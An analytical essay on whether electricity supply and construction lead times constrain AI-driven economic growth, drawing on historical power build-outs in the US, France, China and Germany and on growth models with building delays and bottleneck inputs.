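CREA's *Built for backup, contracted to run* (2026) estimates that China wasted 360 TWh of wind and solar power in the first half of 2026, almost as much as all US solar panels produced in 2025. CREA, a research group that wants China to use less coal, includes wasted power that grid companies do not report, so the number is uncertain. Some of the waste occurs because coal plants are still expected to sign annual contracts for 60 to 70% of the electricity they delivered the year before, which leaves less room for wind and solar even when they are cheaper.

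China also opened 30 GW of coal plants in those six months and closed less than 3 GW. Its coal plants have run at about 51% of capacity over the past decade. Qin and colleagues calculate that this rate would fall to 42% if developers finished the 291 GW already permitted or under construction and coal generation stayed flat.

China's national totals show the same trend. Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026) gives total capacity of 4,160 GW at the end of October, up 10.9% in a year. Output from the larger producers rose only 1.8% in the first ten months. Average running hours were bound to fall as solar's share grew, since panels produce nothing at night, but the gap between capacity growth and output growth is wide enough to be a concern even so.

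Whether the idle coal plants are a waste depends on what happens to demand. Christine Shearer of Global Energy Monitor, which tracks power projects, says each one takes money that could have gone to a more flexible grid. Fishman sees them as a buffer that China could use if AI demand exceeded what its new renewable plants could supply. A US utility that wanted such a buffer would have to persuade a state commission to let it charge customers for the extra capacity.

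Dams have done the most harm to residents. The Three Gorges Dam, which China built between 1994 and 2012, has a capacity of 22.5 GW and displaced about 1.3 million people. Desert solar farms displace far fewer people, so the recent build-out has probably depended less on forced resettlement than the earlier one did.

### The United States from 1950 to 1973

US electricity generation grew from 334 TWh in 1950 to 1,864 TWh in 1973, or 7.8% a year. Most utilities were regulated monopolies that earned a set profit on what they built. New power plants kept getting larger and cheaper to run, so a utility could build ahead of demand and still cut its prices. Customers carried the risk that demand would fall short, which did not happen during those two decades.

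The government had few reviews to suspend, because most of today's did not exist yet. The National Environmental Policy Act became law only near the end of the period, and a court ruling in 1971 forced nuclear regulators to apply it seriously. Power plants also harmed people nearby. Coal plants released most of their sulfur into the air. In 1957, the reservoir behind The Dalles Dam, on the Columbia River, flooded Celilo Falls, where Native American tribes had fished for thousands of years.

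The new environmental laws may have helped end this growth, but demand slowed at the same time. Oil prices jumped in 1973, interest rates rose and customers began to save energy. Utilities that had planned for 7% growth eventually canceled about 100 reactors, and their customers paid for some of them.

The gas boom of the early 2000s is harder to reconcile with the view that environmental law makes fast building impossible, because federal environmental reviews had been required for more than 30 years by 2002. The U.S. Energy Information Administration (2025) reports that 58 GW was added that year, nearly all of it gas, and CSIS puts the total for 2001 to 2005 at more than 220 GW. The 2002 gas plants would count for about 43 GW at the latest share of capacity that PJM credits to combined-cycle plants. By the same method, but with an older PJM share for wind, the 53 GW added in 2025 counts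 for about 17 GW. During the boom, factories could supply the turbines, the grid had spare capacity, and investors overestimated demand.

### France after 1974

In March 1974, a few months after oil prices roughly quadrupled, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced that France would build nuclear plants as fast as it could. The state-owned utility EDF ordered nearly identical reactors in batches from a single supplier. The first reactor at Tricastin took five and a half years to build, from November 1974 to May 1980. France connected about 50 reactors to the grid by 1990, and nuclear power's share of its electricity rose from about 8% to 75%.

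The government launched the program without a vote in parliament. EDF borrowed heavily to pay for it. By the late 1980s the company had more capacity than France needed, though it could sell some of the surplus abroad. Opposition sometimes turned violent, and a protester died in clashes with police at the Creys-Malville reactor site in 1977. In 1981 a new president canceled a plant planned at Plogoff, in Brittany, after long local resistance.

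France no longer builds reactors quickly. EDF began building its next reactor, Flamanville 3, in December 2007 and connected it to the grid in December 2024. France still had a powerful central government and the same state-controlled utility, but it had not started building a reactor for 16 years, many experienced workers had retired, and the design was new and more complicated. A legislature could restore the old approval process in a few months, but rebuilding the skills would take much longer.

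### Germany's gas terminals of 2022

Germany had no terminal for importing liquefied natural gas when Russia invaded Ukraine. Chancellor Olaf Scholz promised two on February 27, 2022, and the first opened at Wilhelmshaven on December 17, less than ten months later. A special law cut the time for public objections to weeks, sent lawsuits straight to the top administrative court, and let officials skip the environmental impact assessment for floating terminals. The US permitting act of 2026 also limits lawsuits but keeps environmental review.

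The government budgeted more than €6 billion for its floating terminals. It could move so fast because it chartered the main piece of equipment, a ship built in 2018 that turns liquefied gas back into vapor. Builders needed to add only a jetty and a short pipeline. Emergency powers would save much less time on a project that has to wait five years for a turbine.

The terminals also supplied fuel rather than electricity, and some other German energy projects remained slow. SuedLink, a power line of about 700 km that will carry wind power to the south, was due in 2022 and is now expected in 2028. Voters could see that a gas shortage might leave their homes cold that winter. People who live beside a proposed site are unlikely to be as tolerant when the shortage is of power for data centers.

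### Growth rates compared

The table gives total electricity, so it leaves out the German terminals. The recent U.S. figures and those for China from 2015 come from Ember. The earlier figures are rounded historical statistics.

| Case | Growth per year | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1950–1973 | 7.8% | 9 years |
| France, 1974–1990 | About 5% | 14 years |
| China, 2000–2010 | About 12% | 6 years |
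| China, 2015–2025 | 6.2% | 12 years |
| United States, 2015–2024 | 0.6% | More than a century |
| United States, 2025 | 3.0% | 23 years |

China's growth of 12% came when it was poor and could copy technology that other countries had already developed. Even that rate is well below the most dramatic forecasts of AI-driven growth. Economists usually use "explosive growth" to mean that the economy expands by about 30% a year. If electricity use grew as fast, it would double every two years and eight months, and no large country has come close to that.

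One part of the electricity system can grow much faster than the whole. French nuclear output rose by more than 20% a year between 1974 and 1990, and Chinese solar output has risen by an average of 35% a year over the past five years. The projection by Smith and colleagues implies that US data centers will use about 22% more electricity each year until 2030. The total increase over the six years is 457 TWh, slightly less than the increase in output from China's wind and solar farms in 2025 alone. History therefore gives no reason to think that supplying those data centers is physically impossible, but it provides little evidence that an entire economy could grow at such rates.

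### What a rich democracy could copy

Texas is a good American example of planning power lines before the power plants are built. In 2005, state lawmakers ordered regulators to choose windy areas and have lines built to them. Utilities finished about 3,600 miles of lines by early 2014 at a cost of about $7 billion, which the state spread across its electricity customers. Texas did this without a one-party government or an emergency, though it had the advantage that the whole network lay within its borders, so it didn't have to negotiate with other states.

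A government could also copy the practice of keeping spare factory capacity, if it were willing to pay for it. Promising to buy unsold turbines would shift the risk of a slump from manufacturers to taxpayers and give manufacturers a reason to add capacity. Politicians might find it hard to defend spending on unwanted turbines, although China's idle coal plants are in effect the same policy on a much larger scale.

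Weak rights to object to projects would be the hardest condition to copy, and it is unclear how much of the speed they explain. Postwar America and France were democracies, but they built before many of today's protections existed. Removing those protections would take away rights that people now use, and residents along the route of a new power line could vote against the politicians responsible.

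### Builders who move to faster places

A country does not have to reform every slow region if developers can build in faster ones. Developers plan to put 40% of the large solar capacity due in 2026, and 53% of the battery capacity, in Texas. CSIS expects data center capacity to more than double in 29 states, including Louisiana and Mississippi, which had almost none until recently. xAI used a state border to come under a different regulator without moving its data center.

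If two regions start with equal electricity use, and one grows by 2% a year and the other by 10%, their combined use grows by 6% in the first year. By the tenth year, the combined rate is 7.3%, because the faster-growing region has become about twice as large as the other and so makes up more of the total.

Models can be trained almost anywhere, but hospitals and households need power where they are. Some data centers are also tied to particular places. Northern Virginia keeps attracting them despite its long waits because it has fiber networks and is close to users. CSIS expects Virginia and Texas together to host about a third of US capacity in 2030.

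The Gulf states offer cheap energy and governments that can approve large projects quickly. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a 1 GW data center in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned 5 GW campus. The United Arab Emirates poured the first concrete for its first four reactors in 2012, and all four, totaling 5.6 GW, were in full operation in 2024. Ember reports that gas fell from 97% of the country's electricity in 2019 to 68% in 2024 as nuclear and solar grew. But a data center there needs US permission to import advanced chips. The region also looks riskier than it did when the partners signed, because the war with Iran in 2026 disrupted gas shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

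The threat of losing investment may also push places with slow regulators to reform, though residents who never wanted the data center may just as easily welcome the loss. A developer who moves from Virginia to Texas or Abu Dhabi avoids a slow regulator but still orders from the same few turbine makers, and so waits just as long for equipment.

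## What delays do to growth rates

A four-year wait for a turbine may only postpone growth, so that each power plant opens four years late but supply grows as fast as it would have anyway. Or it may lower the growth rate, so the shortfall widens every year. The outcome depends largely on whether buyers can pay for capacity long before they use it, and on whether factories and grid operators can handle more projects each year. The harm from the shortfall depends on how well customers can manage with less electricity.

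### Ordering ahead

Let *K* be the capacity installed today, *g* the yearly growth rate and *L* the lead time in years, and suppose that no plants close. To keep growing at the rate *g*, buyers must already have ordered everything due to arrive over the next *L* years, so

outstanding orders = *K* × ((1 + *g*)^*L* − 1).

With a four-year lead time, growth of 10% a year requires orders equal to 46% of installed capacity (1.1⁴ − 1). Doubling every year requires orders equal to 15 times installed capacity (2⁴ − 1). The table shows other cases.

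| Yearly growth | Orders with a 1-year lead time | With 4 years | With 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.03 × installed capacity | 0.13 × | 0.23 × |
| 10% | 0.10 × | 0.46 × | 0.95 × |
| 30% | 0.30 × | 1.9 × | 5.3 × |
| 100% | 1 × | 15 × | 127 × |

A fixed lead time therefore doesn't rule out any growth rate, provided that someone will place the orders. Utilities can manage an order book equal to 46% of installed capacity, but one of 15 times installed capacity is much harder to finance. At $5 billion per gigawatt, a company with one gigawatt running would have to commit $75 billion to power plants that will earn nothing for up to four years.

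Forecasting errors also compound over the lead time. After four years, a buyer who planned for 10% annual growth and got 5% has 20% too much capacity, while one who planned to double every year and got 50% growth has more than three times what it needs. Lenders have seen such forecasts fail. Lovins (2025) recalls that the US coal industry claimed in 1999 that information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020, and warns of another overbuild, this time costing at least $100 billion. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), written for an environmental law group, notes that when a regulated utility builds for data centers that never arrive, its other customers will probably pay, which gives state commissions their own reason to refuse very large advance orders.

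Buyers of on-site power have nevertheless ordered on roughly this scale. Holbrook and colleagues expect 3 GW of computing to run on such power at the end of 2026, which needs about 4.5 GW of generators. To double that capacity every year with a four-year lead time, buyers would need 15 times as much on order, or 68 GW. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of orders. Some may fall through, but the total is large enough to support their forecast of growth above 100% a year.

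### Long waits and limited output

The calculation assumes that factories deliver whatever buyers order, but if orders grow faster than factory output, lead times get longer. Installed capacity cannot keep growing faster than the output of the factories that supply it. GE Vernova's planned expansion of about 11% a year is therefore a better guide to the long-run growth of large gas plants than the length of its backlog.

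The same distinction applies to permits and grid studies. A grid operator that takes four years per study but completes 100 GW of studies every year holds back growth less than one that takes one year per study but completes only 5 GW a year. If the amount completed each year is fixed, the growth rate falls over time. Adding 10 GW a year to a 100 GW system is 10% growth at first, but 5% once the system reaches 200 GW.

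Interconnection queue statistics mostly measure how long projects wait. The number of gigawatts entering service each year, and whether it is rising, is more useful for understanding growth.

### What a year of waiting costs

If a delay only postpones growth, it lowers capacity at any later date by a constant percentage. A one-year delay leaves a system that grows by 3% a year about 3% smaller than it would have been. For US data centers, whose electricity use Smith and colleagues expect to grow by about 22% a year, the reduction is about 18%.

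*Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* (2026) cites an estimate that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data-center capacity planned worldwide by 2030. The IEA's projection for data centers implies growth of 14% a year from 2025 to 2030. If a fifth of that increase slipped past 2030, growth would be 12% a year. The delayed fifth could still arrive in 2031 or 2032, so slower growth to 2030 doesn't prove a permanent loss.

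Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, put a price on the wait. They value each hour that an AI chip sits idle at $2.40, the market rent for an Nvidia H100. A data center with 100,000 chips then loses

100,000 × 8,760 × $2.40 ≈ $2.1 billion

for each year it has no power. It would draw about 131 MW at its peak, so the loss is about $16 billion per gigawatt. That is a sixth of SemiAnalysis's $100 billion, and still three times the price of a gigawatt power plant.

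Newkirk and colleagues find that a grid connection usually has the lowest energy cost. Once they add the value of lost computing, an off-grid system of solar panels and batteries that runs entirely on direct current is the cheapest option in 85% of US locations. That share falls to 55% if a gas plant takes three years instead of four.

The ranking depends on the assumption that solar takes two years everywhere, which ignores counties that refuse solar farms. It also uses power plants' waits in the queue as a stand-in for data centers' waits, and counts every chip as idle from the start of construction, even if the developer hasn't bought it yet. But the ranking is fairly robust to a lower chip-hour price. At the median location, solar beats the grid as long as a chip-hour is worth more than $1.61.

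### Growth that has to pay for itself

Ordering ahead requires money that the existing plants have not yet earned. Suppose instead that nobody will lend, so the owner must pay for new capacity out of what the existing capacity produces. Let *K*(*t*) be capacity at time *t*, and let *a* be the amount of new capacity that one unit's output can pay for in a year. New capacity starts working *L* years after the owner pays for it. Then

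d*K*/d*t* = *a* · *K*(*t* − *L*),

where d*K*/d*t* is the speed at which capacity is growing. The equation means that the capacity of *L* years ago paid for whatever opens today.

Steady growth at a rate *r* has the form *K*(*t*) = *K*₀ · exp(*rt*), where *K*₀ is the starting capacity. Putting this into both sides gives

*r* · *K*₀ · exp(*rt*) = *a* · *K*₀ · exp(*rt*) · exp(−*rL*),

and dividing by *K*₀ · exp(*rt*) leaves

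*r* = *a* · exp(−*rL*).

Since *r* appears on both sides of the equation, solving for it takes a computer or some trial and error. The rate is continuous, so growth over a full year is exp(*r*) − 1. The values are illustrative.

| *a*, per year | Delay *L* | Rate *r* | Growth in a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1.00 | 172% | 8 months |
| 1 | 1 year | 0.57 | 76% | 15 months |
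| 1 | 4 years | 0.30 | 35% | 28 months |
| 10 | 4 years | 0.67 | 96% | 12 months |
| 0.03 | 4 years | 0.027 | 2.7% | 26 years |

Here the delay permanently lowers the growth rate. Making each unit ten times as productive only slightly more than doubles *r*, because each round of reinvestment still takes four years to start contributing to the next. Cutting the delay from four years to two raises *r* from 0.30 to 0.43. Achieving the same gain without shortening the delay would require more than doubling *a*.

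The last row shows why delays have seldom worried people who study ordinary growth. A four-year delay lowers a growth rate of 3% a year by only about a third of a percentage point. A delay removes a larger share of growth when growth would otherwise be faster.

*Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025) traces the economic idea of "time to build" to William Stanley Jevons in 1871. Bambi (2008), in *Endogenous growth and time-to-build*, proved that an economy with reinvestment and a fixed building delay swings above and below steady growth before settling into it. Delays can therefore cause booms and slumps as well as slower growth.

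Erdil and Besiroglu concluded in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) that investment delays could "be safely ignored". In their main example, delays reduce the growth rate to about 62% of its value without delays. That is close to the 57% in the table for a one-year delay, so the two models agree when the delay is short compared with the speed of reinvestment.

The two formulas give different results when growth is very fast, because Erdil and Besiroglu spread the arrival of new capacity over time, so some of it starts operating almost immediately. With an average delay of four years, their formula gives *r* = 0.39 for *a* = 1 and 1.46 for *a* = 10, compared with 0.30 and 0.67 when all capacity takes exactly four years to arrive. Their assumption fits software and small machines fairly well, but it fits a gas plant poorly because the plant produces nothing until its turbine arrives.

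### Robots, factories and a minimum time per round

Today's power industry doesn't closely fit the self-financing model, because power plants don't build other power plants and their owners can usually borrow. The model fits better in scenarios where AI runs factories that build more factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a robot population that finances its own growth could double in months, if factory construction time is not a bottleneck.

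Suppose robots would double every six months without any delay, which corresponds to *a* = 1.39. If each new batch also needed a power plant that took four years to come online, *r* would be 0.35 and the doubling time would be two years. That is four times as long as without the delay, though growth would still be very fast by historical standards.

Growth could also speed up if each round made the next more productive. In some economic models, it reaches infinity at a finite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that a fixed delay prevents this, though growth can still be faster than any exponential. In one of Ord's examples, AI researchers run on computers whose speed they keep doubling. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that takes six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.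 If each doubling had to take at least a year, only three would fit.

Ord calls the time for one round the "generation time". If a process needs a new power plant in every round, its generation time can't be shorter than the plant's lead time. But AI can improve training methods or chip designs too, and some of these improvements run on computers that already have power. Expansion delays would therefore slow a boom in robots and factories much more than one in software.

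### More computing from the same power

AI companies can install chips that do more work per watt. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. If the power available for AI grew by 10% a year, computing could grow by

1.10 × 1.40 − 1 = 0.54, or 54% a year.

EPRI uses a range of 33% to 52% for efficiency, which would give 46% to 67%. To get the full benefit, companies would have to keep replacing old chips, because a better design saves no power in machines that are already running. A chip four years behind the newest needs about 3.8 times (1.4⁴) as much power for the same work, so a power shortage gives companies a strong reason to replace chips early.

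Growth of 54% a year would still be a sharp slowdown for the largest AI models. EPRI finds that the computing used to train them has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Over four years, that trend multiplies computing by 311, while growth of 54% a year multiplies it by less than six. Companies could keep the biggest training runs on trend for a while by giving them a larger share of total computing, since a leading run in August 2025 drew only 100 to 150 MW, or 2 to 3% of US AI capacity.

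The power capacity of the largest AI data centers has so far grown much faster than 10% a year. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3-fold growth a year. This is good evidence that delays have not yet stopped the richest buyers, though the record for one site shows little about total capacity.

### When a scarce input holds back the whole economy

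US GDP rose by 4.4% a year from 2005 to 2025, including inflation, while electricity use rose by only 0.5% a year, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, from Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy. Customers used power more efficiently, and the economy shifted toward industries that use less of it. But power was not scarce in those years, so these changes don't show how well customers or the economy could cope with a shortage.

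The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 1 or more, enough of the other inputs can make up for a shortage of one. If σ is below 1, the scarce input puts a ceiling on output.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such scarce inputs "weak links" and argue that they will slow the effects of AI. Suppose AI performed one set of tasks infinitely well, and those tasks now account for a share *s* of GDP. Output would rise by a factor of

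(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of GDP, so with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, infinitely good software would raise output by only 2%. Infinitely good performance of all cognitive work, estimated at a third of GDP, would raise output by nearly a fifth at the preferred value of σ = 0.3, because the other two-thirds of the economy would limit the gain.

Their weak links are mostly tasks that people do, but the same kind of formula can illustrate a shortage of electricity. Let *Y* be output, *E* electricity and *X* everything else, each equal to 1 today, and let *s* now be electricity's share of production costs, about 2%. Then

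*Y* = ((1 − *s*) · *X*^ρ + *s* · *E*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ.

The table keeps electricity at today's level while everything else grows.

| Other inputs grow to | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.3 | Electricity's share of costs if σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's level | 1.96 times | 1.93 times | 9% |
| 4 times | 3.8 times | 3.4 times | 34% |
| 10 times | 8.5 times | 4.9 times | 81% |
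| No limit | 50 times | 5.3 times | 100% |

When electricity makes up 2% of costs, doubling every other input almost doubles output, even with no additional electricity. A shortage slows growth seriously only after the rest of the economy has far outgrown its power supply. The size of the slowdown depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between electricity and other inputs, which nobody has measured for an economy in that position.

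At ordinary growth rates, electricity supply would take decades to become scarce enough, relative to other inputs, to limit growth. If other inputs grew by 3% a year and electricity by 1%, the ratio of other inputs to electricity would take 35 years to double. If other inputs grew by 30% a year and electricity by 3%, the ratio would quadruple in six years. Electricity is therefore much more likely to limit growth in scenarios where AI transforms the economy than in those where it adds a little to growth.

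### The critics of weak links

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, US growth rises to only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and explodes around 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. Jones (2026) adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

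Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of another version of the paper, on the grounds that automation will happen earlier than Jones assumes. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously they take bottlenecks. According to a summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues built a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

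These critics mostly argue that AI will quickly remove human bottlenecks, which helps with electricity only if AI can also speed up the building of power plants. Erdil and Besiroglu address energy more directly, calculating that the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use. They rate it unlikely (a 10 to 33% chance) that physical bottlenecks will block explosive growth. Sunlight is plentiful enough that energy is not a resource limit, but the calculation doesn't cover how fast anyone could build the panels. For that they rely on China, whose economy has grown by about 10% a year for long periods and 15% at its fastest. Explosive growth would need 30% a year, twice China's fastest rate, though AI would be helping with the building.

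Colmer, Lagakos and Shu tested whether electricity is a weak link in poor countries' economies and concluded that it probably is not. In their model, making the electricity sector more productive raises GDP only modestly in the long run. This weakens the claim that power shortages always cripple growth. But poor countries are not trying to double their electricity use in a few years, so the result may not apply to places that are.

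### What the modeling studies measure

*The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (Carter, King and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm Rhodium Group, models a baseline in which data centers use 10% of US generation in 2030 and a scenario in which they use 14%. In the higher-demand scenario, developers add almost no extra capacity by 2030 because of grid connection queues, permits and the shortage of turbines. Existing gas and coal plants run for more hours instead, and supply 55 to 85% of the additional electricity.

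By 2035 developers have had time to respond to the higher demand, which more than doubles the amount of new solar if clean technology is cheap and fossil fuels are expensive. If gas is cheap, developers mainly build gas plants. The total cost of running the power system is 13 to 15% higher than in the baseline, but household rates rise by only about 2% because data centers share the cost.

On this evidence, delays postpone new capacity and make electricity dirtier and more expensive in the meantime, without preventing growth. But Carter and colleagues assume that the delays last until 2030 and that developers then catch up, so their results can't show whether the delays will ease. Running existing plants for more hours also doesn't help meet the winter peaks that worry PJM.

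Resources for the Future's *Power Delayed* (2025) estimates that postponing a fifth of the wind, solar and gas capacity due between 2028 and 2032 would cost energy users in the United States and Canada $28 billion in 2032. Postponing a set of transmission projects would cost them $22 billion that year. Most of that money would go to electricity and gas producers, who would earn $22 billion more in the first case and $19 billion more in the second. The study leaves out customers who have to postpone a factory, data center or home, and those delays matter most for growth.

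HEC Paris' *AI Data Centers Amplify Grid and Energy Price Risks* (2026) describes a model by Darmouni, Lehner and Zhang, which assumes that the 113 GW of data centers planned by 2035 get power even if nobody builds new plants. Higher electricity prices would then reduce output in the rest of the economy by about $20 billion a year, or 0.07% of GDP. Texas, Virginia and the Carolinas would bear two-thirds of the loss. The national figure is small because electricity is only about 2% of production costs and many fossil-fuel plants could run for more hours. The model does not simulate hourly demand or blackouts. It also can't measure the computing lost when a data center opens late, because it assumes that every data center gets power.

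A Bloomberg Economics study comes closer to measuring lost growth. Slashdot's *Electricity Is Now Holding Back Growth Across the Global Economy* reports that in G20 countries, grid stress one standard deviation above a country's own average is associated with investment about 0.33% of GDP lower. If each dollar of investment adds ten cents a year to output, that would cut growth by about 0.03 percentage points, and the effect would accumulate if the stress lasted. In the Netherlands, 12,000 businesses are waiting for grid connections, and congestion may persist for a decade.

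All of these estimates are small compared with the US economy. None includes what AI might have produced with the missing power, so they would be a poor guide to the cost of delay if AI turns out as valuable as its developers expect.

### What this means for the three views

Narayanan and Kapoor's view that slow institutions set the pace fits best where those institutions can handle only a fixed number of projects a year. PJM put 3 GW into service in 2025, at most 2% of the capacity it counts on. If that annual amount doesn't rise, the growth rate will stay low however early developers apply. Long lead times alone support the view less well. Cowen expects the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year with AI. If electricity grew at the same rate and lead times were four years, developers would need to have only about 10% of installed capacity on order at any time. At that growth rate, Cowen's case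 depends on other limits, such as slow adoption by government.

The effect of delays on rich buyers depends on whose money they use. Suppose an AI company pays for all its growth from gross profit, and a gigawatt costs $38 billion, including $5 billion for the power plant. The table shows the results of the reinvestment formula for the three profit levels used earlier to test SemiAnalysis's payback claim.

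| Gross profit per gigawatt per year | Yearly growth with a 2-year delay | With a 4-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | 91% | 53% |
| $40 billion | 55% | 36% |
| $10 billion | 20% | 16% |

Getting power two years sooner is worth a lot to a profitable company and much less to a marginal one. But no row reaches the yearly doubling that Holbrook and colleagues expect for on-site power, even though the calculation overstates growth by assuming that the company spends nothing on research or salaries. Another assumption, that the company pays the full price at the start, lowers the result. *Time-to-Build, Growth and Welfare*, by Fernández and Ruiz, shows that the growth rate in such models depends on when a project's owner has to pay. Still, growth of 100% a year would almost certainly need continuing loans or new shareholders. The richest buyers can avoid the delays as long as investors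 will fund orders many times larger than the existing business, so a fall in AI share prices could slow these buyers more than waiting for a permit would.

Shorter waits bring lasting faster growth only if more projects also get through each year. If a grid operator halves its study time but completes the same amount of work annually, some plants are brought forward once, and growth then returns to its old rate. Shorter waits also let buyers commit less money in advance. For a business that doubles every year, cutting the lead time from four years to two reduces the necessary orders from 15 times its installed capacity to three times. Many more lenders could finance the smaller orders, so such a reform could help small developers more than it helps Microsoft.
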